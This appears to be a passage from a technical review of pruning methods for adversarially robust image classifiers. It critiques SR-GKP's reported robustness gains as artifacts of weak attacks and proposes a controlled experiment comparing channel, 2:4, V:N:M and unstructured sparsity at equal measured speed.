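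Smooth kernels, in which neighbouring weights have similar magnitudes, respond less to fine detail. SR-GKP sorts the filters by smoothness and distributes them so that every set has a similar mix. It then searches for kernels to keep, ranking each candidate selection by how smooth its kernels are and how much they differ from one another.

The table compares ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-10 with about 44% of their operations removed. Only the Robust-ADMM network had adversarial training. FGSM has a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and PGD takes three steps with a budget of 8/255.

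| Method | Removes | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | – | 93.24 | 39.64 | 42.58 |
| FPGM | Filters | 93.60 | 44.96 | 44.66 |
| TMI-GKP | Grouped kernels | 93.95 | 44.09 | 44.51 |
| SR-GKP | Grouped kernels | 94.08 | 45.17 | 44.85 |
| Robust-ADMM | Filters | 78.37 | 27.84 | 61.15 |

SR-GKP leads FPGM, an ordinary filter-pruning method, by only 0.2 points under both attacks. Zhong and colleagues report each method's best training epoch separately for each attack, so a difference this small means little.

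The attacks are too weak to measure robustness. An ordinarily trained network should have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, yet the unpruned network keeps 42.58%. The PGD attack takes three steps of 2/255, so unless it starts from a random point, it can change a pixel by at most 6/255 of the allowed 8/255. Even a change of that size should break most ordinary networks, so there may be another fault, such as incorrect input scaling.

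Robust-ADMM's network is 16 points ahead of SR-GKP under PGD but far behind under FGSM. Zhong and colleagues conclude that its defence does not carry over to other attacks. A simpler explanation is that the FGSM attack used a budget of 0.1 (25.5/255), about three times the usual training budget on CIFAR-10.

Under three-step PGD at 4/255 on ImageNet, SR-GKP raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 6.66% to 8.08% in one test but lowered it from 9.27% to 7.85% in another, which started from a different dense network. The method therefore has no established advantage in robustness. Its pattern may still be useful for adversarially trained networks, since it offers more choice in what to remove than channel pruning and runs in standard software.

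### An experiment that would decide

A direct test would prune four copies of one adversarially trained network, one by channel, one to 2:4 sparsity, one to V:N:M sparsity and one without any structure. All four would use the same method to learn importance scores on the adversarial loss, the same training objective and the same number of fine-tuning epochs. The 2:4 and V:N:M copies would have their channels reordered before pruning.

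The copies would need to have the same measured running time on the same device with the same batch size. Earlier measurements from different networks and GPUs give a rough idea of how many weights each copy could keep. The channel figures assume that running time is proportional to the number of operations.

| Pattern | Weights kept at 1.3× speed | Weights kept at 1.7× speed |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | 77% | 59% |
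| 2:4 | 50% | Probably out of reach |
| V:N:M | 25% to 50% | 25% |
| Unstructured, on a GPU | 2% to 8% | Out of reach |

The unstructured row is optimistic because it comes from single layers and a dense baseline that did not use tensor cores. Even so, channel pruning keeps the most weights at both speeds. Ye and colleagues' ResNet lost only 1.3 points under PGD with about a quarter of its weights left, so a channel-pruned network with 59% or 77% might lose almost nothing on CIFAR-10. The experiment should therefore include ImageNet, where robust networks have less spare capacity and differences should be easier to see. A second run on a CPU would test unstructured pruning more fairly.

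Every copy would be evaluated with AutoAttack on the full test set. Results vary between runs, so each pattern needs several networks. With five runs per pattern and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, similar to HARP's, the standard error of the difference between two patterns would be about 0.3 points, small enough to detect a one-point gap.

Reparameterized training helped channel pruning far more than weight pruning, so the experiment should compare the patterns twice, first with ordinary weights and then with the best available training for each. 2:4 sparsity would be the better compromise on that hardware if it led channel pruning by more than a point at equal speed in both comparisons. If its lead disappeared with better training, channel pruning would be the simpler choice.
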